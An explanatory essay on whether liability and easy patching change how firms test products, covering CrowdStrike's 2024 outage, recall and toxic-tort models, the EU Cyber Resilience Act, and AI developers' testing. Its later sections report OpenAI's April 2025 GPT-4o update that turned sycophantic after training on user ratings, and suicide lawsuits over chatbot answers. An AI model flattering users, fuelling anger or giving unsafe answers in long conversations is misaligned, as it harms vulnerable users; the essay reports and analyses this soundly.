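Many vendors now run their programs on their own servers, and customers use them over the internet. These vendors bear a larger share of the cost of defects than they would if customers ran the programs on their own machines. This resembles an increase in liability, so one might expect these vendors to test more.

Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, find the opposite. In their model, a vendor that hosts its software releases it earlier and with more defects than one that doesn't, and then fixes a smaller proportion of them. The hosting vendor makes a larger profit, even though defects cost it more. Its lower quality isn't necessarily bad for society, because it may still leave fewer defects after patching than is efficient.

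One possible explanation for these results is that a vendor can deal with a defect on its own servers more cheaply than thousands of customers can on theirs. Customers who install software themselves expect some trouble and pay less for the software, so the vendor already bears part of the cost of defects through a lower price. Hosting the software shifts more of that cost to the vendor but could reduce the total. Making a firm pay for defects need not lead to more testing if the same change makes defects cheaper to deal with.

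### A browser released every six weeks

Some evidence on testing itself comes from the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, moved in 2011 from major releases about a year apart to one every six weeks. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2012) found in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* that users did not encounter significantly more bugs after release under the faster schedule, and that Mozilla fixed bugs sooner. But the remaining bugs tended to crash the browser earlier in a session.

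*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, 2015) examined Mozilla's records of tests, most of them manual. Before Mozilla switched to rapid releases, it ran all its tests on a major release. Afterwards it ran a narrower set focused on the riskiest features. Each release therefore got less testing, but it also contained fewer changes to test.

This evidence comes closer to measuring testing than anything available for cars or drugs, but it covers only one browser, which Mozilla gives away, and easy updates were only one reason for the new release schedule. It suggests that a firm that can easily update its product may spread its testing over many small releases, so counting tests per release could exaggerate the decline in testing.

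### Faster repairs

Research on security flaws mostly measures how fast vendors repair them after release. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws shared by several vendors' products. They found that vendors' patching times responded to rivals in the same market with the same flaw and to vendors in other markets that shared it. The second effect may arise because the first vendor to publish a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, which leaves the others less time to fix it.

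*Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors released patches faster under legislative pressure. Vendors also fixed flaws that could expose or corrupt data sooner than flaws that could only make a system unavailable.

None of this shows that vendors tested more before release. A vendor can halve its repair time by keeping more engineers on call, without changing its tests. Faster repair also reduces the harm from each missed bug, so in Spier's model it would, if anything, make finding bugs before release less valuable. It could instead lead to more testing if rushed patches cost the vendor more than preventing the bugs.

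### Laws that make companies admit to breaches

Data breach notification laws put pressure on companies that use software by requiring them to tell customers if somebody gains unauthorised access to their personal data. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes the usual theory that companies improve their security because they fear losing customers after a breach.

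California passed the first American data breach disclosure law in 2002. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, used it as a natural experiment, comparing the server software of companies based in California with that of companies elsewhere. Web servers usually report their software version when a browser opens a website, and the Internet Archive has saved these reports for years, which let Murciano-Goroff track the software of 213,810 companies.

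The law led Californian companies to use server software that was on average about ten days, or 2 per cent, newer. Among the 1,000 most popular websites, the difference was about a month. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest. The comparison may understate the effect, because companies in other states also had to comply if they had Californian customers, and some may have improved their security too.

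Other studies find broader changes. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports that companies subject to the laws had fewer breaches, were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and more often fixed weaknesses in their IT controls. Studies disagree on whether the laws reduced breaches. Murciano-Goroff describes a study by Miller and Tucker, who found that hospitals encrypted more data because of the laws. Many of the laws do not require a company to notify customers if the stolen data was encrypted, so encryption let hospitals avoid notification without making a break-in less likely.

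The Californian companies in Murciano-Goroff's study were quicker to install updates to server software written by others. That is closer to a car owner booking a recall repair than to a carmaker running more crash tests. A software vendor might test more if its customers began to demand it, but Murciano-Goroff didn't look for that effect.

### Patches that nobody installs

Many organisations ignore patches, just as car and heater owners often ignore recalls. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024), in *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements*, followed more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations that used the Apache web server between 2000 and 2018. They found that 57 per cent were running versions with severe security flaws although a secure version was available. About three-quarters at some point put off an update for a severe security flaw for at least six months.

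Organisations installed small updates faster than large ones, and those with cloud hosting had fewer unpatched flaws. Busy websites were more likely to have unpatched flaws, even though they had more to lose from an attack. The cost and inconvenience of updating seem to have mattered more than the risk of an attack.

A patch costs the vendor the same however many customers install it. If the licence protects the vendor from damages, the vendor has little reason to worry about customers who don't install it. In 2017 hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw for which a patch had been available for two months, and exposed information about more than 143 million people. Most of those people had never chosen to do business with Equifax or with the developers of its server software. Cheap patches are therefore a poor reason to cut back on security testing unless updates install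 automatically.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Automatic updates can also cause failures. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to a Reuters report by Stempel. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors a computer for signs of attack. The company changes the program fairly rarely, but often sends out files describing new kinds of attack to protect customers quickly. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces a failure to a new type of description that the company added in February 2024. It had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Any file that required a check of the 21st field would make the program read past the end of its list and crash the computer.

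CrowdStrike had tested the new type, partly with a fixed set of 12 automated cases. In all of them, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The first files of this type, in March and April, also used a wildcard there and worked normally. One of the July files required a particular value. A separate checking tool approved it because the tool was also built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike released the file, relying on that approval, the tests in March and the earlier successes.

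Repeating the same 12 test cases would not have revealed the fault, but the missing test would have taken very little effort. Delta Air Lines claims that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the July file on a single computer.

CrowdStrike's practices before the outage fit the substitution effect. New versions of the Falcon program went through stress tests, long-running tests and Microsoft's certification. The attack files, which the company could replace within hours, got much lighter checks. Urgency explains part of this difference, since customers are exposed to a new kind of attack until the file arrives. The company also seems to have believed that a data file could not do as much damage as a new version of the program.

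CrowdStrike could send a corrected file quickly, but the repair was still slow and laborious for customers. Computers that kept crashing couldn't download the file, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took ten days to get about 99 per cent of the machines back online.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's own report, dated 6 August 2024, lists changes to both design and testing. The program now checks that a value exists before reading it, and the tool that builds the program rejects a mismatch in the number of fields. The company added automated tests that use non-wildcard values in every field and began to test each new file before release. It also hired two outside firms to review its code.

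The remaining changes limit the damage from a bad file that passes the tests. CrowdStrike now releases new files in stages, first to a small group of computers and then, if nothing goes wrong, to larger groups. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. If the July file had gone first to 1 per cent of the computers it eventually crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million. Gradual release is partly a substitute for testing, because the first customers test the file. It works well for faults that appear within minutes, but much less well for a security flaw that attackers discover a year later.

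CrowdStrike made most of these changes within weeks, before Delta sued in October 2024, and no court had to order the extra testing. Its lawyers must have expected claims from the first day, and shareholders sued on 30 July. But the company also had to persuade customers to stay, so the timing does not show whether it acted out of fear of damages or fear of losing business.

Delta says the outage forced it to cancel 7,000 flights, affected about 1.3 million people and cost it more than $500 million, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower fraud claim. She dismissed the product liability claim, and her ruling suggests that the contract may cap any damages, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit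 against CrowdStrike*. Both sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026.

The other main lawsuits have failed. A federal court in Texas dismissed the passengers' suit in June 2025, holding that the law deregulating airlines barred their claims. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in May 2026. The Texas court also dismissed the shareholders' suit in January 2026.

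CrowdStrike's expenses from the outage, after insurance, were $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies*. Another $18.1 million in the following quarter brought the total to about $196 million. That is roughly $24 for each computer that crashed, and less than 40 per cent of what Delta alone says it lost. CrowdStrike also offered customers special packages after the outage.

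An expected bill of this size would already justify trying every file on one computer, even if disasters were very rare. If one file in 100,000 caused such an outage, the test would save almost $2,000 per file on average. CrowdStrike therefore probably skipped the test because nobody saw the need for it. Larger damages would have added little to the case for the test, but they might have led managers to spend more time looking for gaps in the testing.

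### Recalls without a visit to the dealer

Some carmakers can now repair software faults by wireless update, which makes a recall almost as cheap as patching other software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars new warnings and controls wirelessly. If each car had needed a $100 workshop visit, the repairs would have cost about $200 million.

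A wireless update also reaches owners who would ignore a letter. But an update that reaches every car can still be inadequate. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's remedy, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. Carmakers also cannot always be sure that an update has arrived, which is why Ford repeated some of its software recalls in 2025.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has even more control over repairs because it operates the cars itself. In December 2023, two of its taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo updated its fleet within weeks. When it filed a recall in February 2024, it had already repaired all 444 vehicles covered.

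Waymo resembles the vendor in Choudhary and Zhang's model, who runs its own software and pays for more of the defects. Waymo could have found this fault in a simulation, but only if somebody had thought to include a badly towed truck. After the crash, its engineers could add the case to their tests and check every later version against it. Experience on the road can therefore improve later testing, but other drivers and pedestrians bear part of the risk while the company learns.

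Neither case shows that Tesla or Waymo tested less because it could patch later. Showing that would require comparing similar features, such as emergency braking, in cars that can and cannot receive wireless updates. Recall counts would be a particularly bad measure. Tesla's recall of 2 million cars is very large by that measure, but the repairs probably cost less than a workshop recall of a few thousand.

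### Duties before sale in Europe

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates testing and design more directly. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from smart watches to apps. Cars and medical devices have their own rules. A new EU directive on product liability also covers software, but the Cyber Resilience Act applies even if nobody is harmed.

The Act is coming into force in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). This duty covers only products already on sale, including those sold before September.

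The duties before sale apply from 11 December 2027. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) explains that products must then reach the market with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. Manufacturers will have to document how they comply. Most can assess their own products, but an independent body must check higher-risk ones, such as firewalls and smart cards. Regulators will be able to withdraw products from sale and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €250 million, far more than the $35 million General Motors paid over its ignition switches.

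The ban on known flaws would do little by itself to make manufacturers look for unknown ones, so the Act also requires regular security tests. For most products, though, the manufacturer judges whether its own tests are good enough, and customers still can't easily see how it tested.

The duty to patch could encourage testing too. Manufacturers will have to provide free security updates for at least five years in most cases. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws at launch, and fixing one after release costs $50,000. A vendor that would fix only 40 of them without the law expects to spend an average of $20,000 per flaw. A $1 million round of testing that finds and removes 30 flaws before launch would save it only $600,000 in later fixes, so it skips the testing. If the law makes it fix every flaw, the same testing saves $1.5 million in fixes and is worth the cost. The saving is smaller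 if nobody would have noticed some of those flaws after release, since the vendor wouldn't have had to patch them.

Small developers may respond by selling less software in Europe. Ron Elemans, quoted in Tsai's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), calls the coming requirements "extremely heavy". He objects that a developer's five-year obligations restart whenever somebody buys the same version of an app. A developer could shorten these obligations by withdrawing old versions sooner, which would involve no extra testing.

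Researchers will struggle to measure the Act's effect by comparing Europe with the United States, because vendors usually sell the same program in both. They could instead compare products that need an independent check with similar ones that don't. They would need to count the flaws that outsiders find in the first months after each release, before and after December 2027, and allow for attackers and security researchers searching harder over the same period.

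## Can liability discourage manufacturers from looking for defects?

A ban on selling software with known flaws can discourage vendors from looking for them, and lawsuits can create the same problem. The prospect of paying damages gives a firm a reason to test its product more, but also a reason to avoid discovering defects, because testing leaves records that an injured person's lawyer can usually demand to see in an American lawsuit.

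### When knowing saves money

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, argues that strict liability leads a firm to investigate a danger whenever society would want it to, because the firm must pay for any harm whether or not it knew of the danger.

Suppose a maker of gas heaters thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its new model leaks. A leak would do $50 million of harm, and an $8 million seal would prevent it. Without further information, the firm sells the heater without the seal, because the expected damages of $5 million are less than the price of the seal. A $1 million test would show whether the model leaks. With the test, the firm's expected cost would be $1.8 million: $1 million for the test plus a one-in-ten chance of paying $8 million for the seal. The firm runs the test because it reduces expected costs by $3.2 million.

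Strict liability gives a firm the right incentive to test only if the firm pays for all the harm and the test gives a clear answer. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) cites work by Friehe and Schulte, who found that the incentive is no longer quite right when an investigation may be inconclusive. The firm must also expect to pay the same damages for a given injury whether or not it has tested, but in practice it often can't.

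### What a test record can prove

An injured person has to show that the product caused the injury. Suppose the leaking gas causes headaches and memory loss, which have many other causes. Without test results from the maker, victims collect for only 30 per cent of the harm. Selling the heater untested then costs the firm $1.5 million on average, which is less than the $1.8 million it would spend on the test and, if necessary, the seal. The firm therefore skips the test, although society would still gain $3.2 million from it. Testing and then ignoring a bad result would be worse for the firm than not testing, because the result could help every victim collect.

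A report can also show that the firm knew of the danger. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) treats this as the more expensive problem, since American juries can add punitive damages if a firm consciously disregarded a serious risk. The threat is probably greatest for dangers that a firm finds and doesn't fix. A maker that discovers a leak and seals it has little to fear from its own report. But if it decides that the risk is too small to justify the cost of a seal, the memo explaining that decision could look terrible in court, even though the decision may be reasonable. Firms therefore have the most reason to avoid testing for rare dangers that are expensive to remove.

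Negligence law encourages manufacturers to test, because test records help a firm's defence and a court may find the firm careless if it did not test. But a claimant who says the firm should have tested for longer must normally prove that the longer test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody ran that test.

Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that when conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Where judges apply this reasoning to a firm's failure to test, not knowing about a defect protects the firm much less.

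### Recalls that invite lawsuits

A firm faces a similar choice when it gets bad news about a product already on sale. In the preliminary paper *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, Ben-Shahar (2005) argues that heavy liability can delay recalls. A recall prevents further injuries, but past customers also learn from it whom to sue. Ben-Shahar assumes that courts treat the recall as a confession, so that even people whose injuries had another cause win damages.

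In a hypothetical example, a company sees early signs that its painkiller causes heart attacks, and thinks there is a one in two chance that it does. If the drug is dangerous, past patients have suffered $20 million of harm from heart attacks, and future patients would suffer another $40 million. Half of these attacks would have happened without the drug. Future sales would bring the company $8 million, which is also what the drug is worth to patients.

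If the company keeps selling, its expected damages are half of the $60 million, multiplied by the one-in-two chance that the drug is dangerous, or $15 million. Income of $8 million from sales reduces the expected loss to $7 million. If it withdraws the drug, all past patients who had heart attacks sue and win, and the expected damages are $10 million. So the company keeps selling, even though future sales would do $10 million of expected harm for $8 million of benefit.

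More generally, let V be the value of future sales and q the chance that the product is dangerous. H is the harm that future customers would then suffer, *s* is the share of it that the product causes, and *a* is the ratio of past to future sales. Society gains from a recall if V < qH*s*, but the firm recalls the product only if

V < qH × [*s* − *a*(1 − *s*)].

The term *a*(1 − *s*) represents the extra claims that a recall attracts. It grows with the number of units the firm has already sold, so the firm becomes more reluctant to recall a product the longer it has been on sale. The term is also larger when the injury has many other possible causes.

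The same reluctance makes research less valuable to the company. A study that settled whether the painkiller was dangerous would be worth $4 million to society, because it might allow patients to keep a safe drug. It would be worth only $1 million to the company, because a bad result would lead to a withdrawal and many lawsuits. In a 1982 asbestos case, New Jersey's highest court suggested that making firms pay for dangers discovered after sale would encourage safety research. Ben-Shahar's model predicts that it would discourage such research on products already on the market.

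Recalls attract lawsuits. Ben-Shahar reports that nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the 2001 recall, and that nearly 15,000 suits followed within a year. But many of the plaintiffs may already have had good claims before the recall and not known what had harmed them. The figures also don't show that Bayer delayed the recall.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have adopted in some form, is already a partial solution. It prevents a claimant from using a repair or other safety measure taken after an injury to prove that the firm was negligent or the product was defective. In Ben-Shahar's model, if the rule keeps the proportion of successful claims the same as it would have been without a recall, the firm recalls the product at the right time and does the right amount of research.

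In practice, the rule gives firms less protection than that when they repair a product. A recall still alerts victims and their lawyers, who can look for other evidence. Claimants may also mention a later repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the firm denies it. The rule doesn't make testing before launch any less risky for the firm, because it doesn't cover tests done before anyone is injured.

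Ben-Shahar would reduce liability after a recall, but some reductions could discourage recalls. Hua (2011), in *Product Recall and Liability*, considers a rule that ends a firm's future liability once it has made a recall. More owners then return the product, and the firm may become less willing to recall it, presumably because each return costs money.

Ben-Shahar suggests in the closing remarks that a firm that fears a late recall may delay its launch to look for unknown risks, because the fewer units it has sold when a risk is discovered, the fewer past customers can sue. The fear that discourages research after launch could therefore increase testing before it. Ben-Shahar does not model this, and adds that the same fear could keep useful products off the market.

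### A regulator that acts only after launch

A firm can also lose money by learning that its product is harmful, if the finding leads to a fine or ban. Figueroa and colleagues model a firm that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its possible harm. Spending more on investigation makes the firm more likely to learn how harmful the product is, but makes the product less likely to work. Whatever the firm learns becomes public.

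The regulator can act only once the product is on sale. If the harm is known, it can either ban the product or allow it and fine the firm, with the fine going to consumers. If the harm is unknown, it can investigate at its own expense. If that fails, it may be able to ban the product as a precaution, but it can't fine the firm without evidence. The regulator cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profit, so it is more cautious than is best for society.

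Figueroa and colleagues then find that rules correcting this bias would leave the firm with no reason to investigate. Suppose a product is worth $10 million to consumers, not counting any harm, and earns the firm another $10 million. Society gains as long as the harm is below $20 million.

If the expected harm is $15 million and nobody knows more, the product should stay on sale and the firm keeps its whole profit. Evidence that the harm is $14 million would lead to a fine of at least $4 million, because without the fine consumers would lose overall and the regulator would ban the product. Evidence that the harm is $25 million would lead to a ban, so the firm can't gain from either discovery.

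If the expected harm is $30 million, the regulator should ban the product unless somebody shows that it is safer than expected. The firm would gain nothing by proving that the harm is only $12 million, because it would then pay a fine equal to its entire $10 million profit. The fine has to be that high because the regulator would otherwise see too little benefit in finding out whether a banned product was safe enough to sell.

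The firm will investigate its product if the rules deliberately make the regulator less efficient. When the product's expected harm exceeds its value to consumers, the threat of a precautionary ban, combined with lower fines and a limited budget for the regulator, lets the firm gain by showing that the product should be allowed. This resembles a system that requires approval before sale, where a firm earns nothing without evidence.

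The distortion isn't always worthwhile. In simulations where consumers and the firm each gain 1 from the product, the firm should spend 34 to 40 per cent of its budget on investigation when the expected harm is between 1.22 and 1.49, but the best available rules lead it to spend nothing. When the expected harm is 1.65 or more, they lead it to spend 38 to 46 per cent. If the expected harm is less than the product's worth to consumers, none of these rules can make the firm investigate.

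Competition further weakens the incentive to investigate when the winner takes the whole market. In another simulation, a firm without rivals spends 47.5 per cent of its budget on investigation, while each of two competitors spends between 0 and 31 per cent. They spend least when the firm that puts more into development is almost sure to win.

These results apply to products that a firm cannot easily modify, such as asbestos, lead paint and tobacco. The heater maker gains from its test because it can fit a seal, but the firm in this model can only sell the product or lose it. The model is therefore of little use for a scooter hinge or software, where firms test mainly to find something to fix. It also leaves out concealment. Figueroa and colleagues think allowing firms to hide their findings could make them investigate either more or less.

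### Untested chemicals and hidden defects

Makers of toxic substances are the usual example of firms that choose not to learn whether their products are harmful. The diseases these substances cause often take years to appear and have other causes, so a victim can rarely prove a claim without scientific studies, and the manufacturer is often best placed to do them. Ramakrishnan cites a 1997 article in which the law professor Margaret Berger explains why a company might sensibly decide that testing a substance and publishing the results would hurt its interests. Berger proposed dropping the requirement that victims prove a substance can cause their disease, so that manufacturers could no longer avoid liability through ignorance.

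Companies did little testing of chemicals. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency looked for six basic kinds of toxicity data on the roughly 3,000 chemicals that firms made or imported in the largest quantities. It found all six for only 7 per cent and none for 43 per cent. This fits Berger's argument but doesn't show that lawsuits were to blame, since tests also cost money, the law rarely required them, and customers seldom asked for the results.

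Large studies of the safety of silicone breast implants came after lawsuits. Companies had sold the implants since the 1960s without large studies of whether they caused disease elsewhere in the body. In 1991 a jury ordered Dow Corning, the best-known maker, to pay one woman more than $7 million, most of it in punitive damages. The FDA restricted the implants in 1992 because the makers had not proved them safe, and thousands more women sued. A Mayo Clinic study published in 1994 compared 749 women with implants with about twice as many without them and found no increase in connective-tissue disease.

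The lawsuits and the FDA's restrictions both drew attention to the question, so it is hard to say how much research the lawsuits alone prompted. The research came roughly thirty years after the first sales. Fear of liability probably doesn't explain the delay, since few women had sued before the 1980s and the FDA did not demand full safety data until 1991.

With cars, the evidence mostly concerns defects that companies had already found. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2021) reports that a criminal investigation found Toyota had known about its unintended-acceleration problem in 2007 and decided not to report it. Toyota paid $1.2 billion in 2014 to settle the charge. The US government found that General Motors had known about its ignition-switch defect as early as 2004, ten years before the recall, and the company paid $900 million to settle. Both settlements were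 far larger than the regulator's own fines.

Cho and colleagues use a purely theoretical model to explain when a carmaker will hide a defect. The carmaker privately sees signs of a possible defect, such as a run of warranty claims, and decides whether to report them. The American regulator discourages buyers by announcing investigations as it opens them, whereas the British regulator announces nothing until it has confirmed a defect.

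In the model, carmakers under both systems hide defects that probably exist but would do only moderate harm. Those under the American system also hide possible defects that could do serious harm but may well not exist, because they would lose many sales after an announcement even if the suspicion proved wrong. Cho and colleagues suggest that regulators keep an investigation confidential when the potential harm is serious. They note that the best-known cover-ups came to light in the United States and not in Britain, but that might only be because American prosecutors looked harder.

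The carmaker in this model gets its warning without testing, so the model can't show whether fear of the consequences would make a carmaker test less. Toyota and General Motors didn't lack information either. Both cases are good evidence that firms hide what they know, though fear of a recall and of lost sales may have mattered as much as fear of damages.

The evidence that liability reduces testing is much weaker and consists largely of models and legal argument. Some results point the other way. For example, Galasso and Luo found that medical device makers filed more safety patents while facing lawsuits. But researchers are more likely to detect concealment than missing tests, because a hidden report may surface in a lawsuit or criminal investigation, while a firm that skips a test may leave no evidence. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that firms rarely avoid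 testing for fear of liability.

### Why AI developers may be a harder case

Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be worse for companies that develop advanced AI models. Regulators can order a chemical company to test a substance, and they can investigate a carmaker that hides a defect. These powers offset some of the advantage of not knowing about a risk. AI developers face much less of this pressure, although Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York now require leading developers to adopt safety protocols.

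Society also depends more on AI developers than on carmakers to discover the dangers of their products. AI developers have most of the expertise and the most advanced models, and some of the most serious risks, such as a model evading human control, are still poorly understood. If a carmaker avoids a crash test, the type of danger is already known and an outside laboratory can buy the car and crash it, but if an AI developer avoids a new kind of test, nobody else may have the access or the knowledge to run it.

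Liability could affect how a developer releases a model. A developer can log what customers do when they use the model through the developer's servers. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy without leaving such a log, and victims of a cyberattack would struggle to prove which model the attackers had used. Because victims must prove causation, developers have an incentive to publish the weights, which is the riskier form of release, although under negligence they also have to consider how a jury would judge that choice. Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem.

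The main reply is that a developer accused of negligence needs evidence of careful testing, and OpenAI has already relied on its tests in court. Unlike the firm in Figueroa and colleagues' model, a developer can also retrain a model or add safeguards after a bad result, so test records will often show that the developer found a danger and reduced it. This reply is weaker for rare, severe risks that developers don't know how to remove, because a record of such a risk helps a claimant if the developer releases the model anyway.

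Ramakrishnan predicts that AI developers will test less because they fear lawsuits, but bases this on experience with other dangerous products and has no data showing that it happens in AI. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or independent experts checking that developers investigate the risks properly. Compulsory tests would prevent developers from avoiding knowledge of the dangers the tests cover, but developers would still decide whether to look for dangers the regulator had not thought of.

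## What have lawsuits and incidents changed in AI developers' testing?

AI developers publish more about their tests than carmakers do, so outsiders can sometimes date a change in testing and check what happened just before it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has left an unusually full record because it has had several public failures and faces dozens of lawsuits. But companies rarely mention the tests they decide not to run, so the record is little help in judging whether fear of lawsuits also makes them avoid looking for dangers.

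### What developers test before a release

OpenAI described its testing routine in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff first run offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced colleagues then talk to the model to catch problems that don't show up in the scores. Safety evaluations check mainly whether the model would help a malicious user do harm, but also how it answers questions about suicide or health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI checks whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it asks insiders and outsiders to attack the safeguards, a practice developers call red teaming. The last step is an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model and OpenAI looks at their ratings and how they use it.

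In spring 2025, a model had to pass OpenAI's main safety evaluations before it could launch, but the company used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress. For major launches, OpenAI summarises its safety tests in a public document called a system card.

Even a large test can miss a rare fault, just as a drug trial can miss a rare side effect. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of producing one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, about 5,000 people would get a dangerous answer every week.

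### The flattering update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. The update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from training, in which a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

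The A/B test could hardly have caught this, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users and the test measured whether users were pleased. CrowdStrike's checking tool had a similar weakness, since it relied on the same wrong assumption as the file it approved. OpenAI's offline evaluations also looked good, because none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers did feel that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and launched it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites the lack of a sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely.

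By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it announced changes to its testing. It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and could now block a launch because of a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results were good. It would also give more weight to testers' impressions and let volunteers try some models early.

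Withdrawing the update was quick and presumably cheap, which in theory gives a developer less reason to test the next one. OpenAI still promised more testing, although no court or regulator had ordered it to and the first suit blaming ChatGPT for a suicide was four months away. Users had been posting embarrassing examples online, so the most likely causes are publicity and alarm within the company, though the two are hard to separate. OpenAI kept at least one of its promises. GPT-5's system card, published on 7 August 2025, included a sycophancy test on which GPT-5 scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better).

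### Garcia and Raine

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company's Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

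Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The settlement covered several similar suits, and Fortune (2026) reports that the filings gave no details and contained no admission of liability. So no court decided what tests a careful chatbot maker should have run, and other developers can't tell how much the suits cost.

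Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, and that November it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. These steps, its best-known response, did not involve testing. The restriction may protect teenagers better than any test, but it resembles the scooter firm's option of leaving the business.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had begun talking to ChatGPT in September 2024. They blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and its tendency to flatter (Fortune, 2025). Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so that update played no part in his death. The Raines also say that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

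OpenAI answered in November 2025 that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental-health testing before release. It also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that a federal law shielding online platforms barred the claims. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had rushed the model to market without full testing, as reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

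Both sides could be right about the tests. A model that responds safely to 99 per cent of worrying messages will do very well in a test that scores one answer at a time. But if a user sends 200 such messages and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the suit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which would make that chance even higher.

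The Raines' case is still pending, and the litigation could last for years. In February 2026 a California court combined it with other suits for pre-trial work under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

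### The mental-health tests

OpenAI announced its clearest addition to routine testing on 27 October 2025, two months after the Raines sued. Its launch tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, and it said it would also test future models for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for other mental-health emergencies, such as psychosis. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, which would be more than a million people. On deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated scoring rated 91 per cent of an updated GPT-5's answers as acceptable, compared with 77 per cent for the version released in August.

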